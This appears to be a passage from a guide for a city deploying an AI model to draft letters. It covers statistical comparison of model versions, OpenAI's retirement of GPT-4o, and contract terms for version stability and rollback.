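A deployer's evidence applies to the version it tested. The city can compare a new version with the old one by giving both the same 400 letters. Suppose the old version gets 6 letters wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, including 4 that both get wrong. Then only the old version got 2 letters wrong, and only the new one got 6 wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the city can't conclude that the new version is worse. It can still read those eight letters to see whether the new errors are more serious.

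The city can do this only while both versions are available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. On 29 January 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025 would still be half a million people.

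Fifteen days is a short time for an organisation. If the city's experts can check 40 letters a day, testing 400 takes two working weeks and leaves almost no time to correct the instructions and test again. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep GPT-4o longer in custom versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. The model also remained available through the API, and OpenAI promised advance notice before removing it there.

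Before it signs a contract, the city should ask the supplier for

- a fixed version that doesn't change without notice;
- notice of changes to filters, system prompts and default settings as well as to the model;
- a period with both versions available that is long enough for two full tests;
- a way to return to the old version during that period; and
- a list of known problems and a contact for reporting new ones.

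The second item matters because a product can become worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the faults in Claude Code to three changes that also affected two related products but not the API. Developers have good reasons to retire old versions, since each one takes computing capacity and may have flaws that newer ones don't. If a supplier can't offer a long overlap between versions, the city should keep enough staff to write the letters themselves while it tests the replacement.
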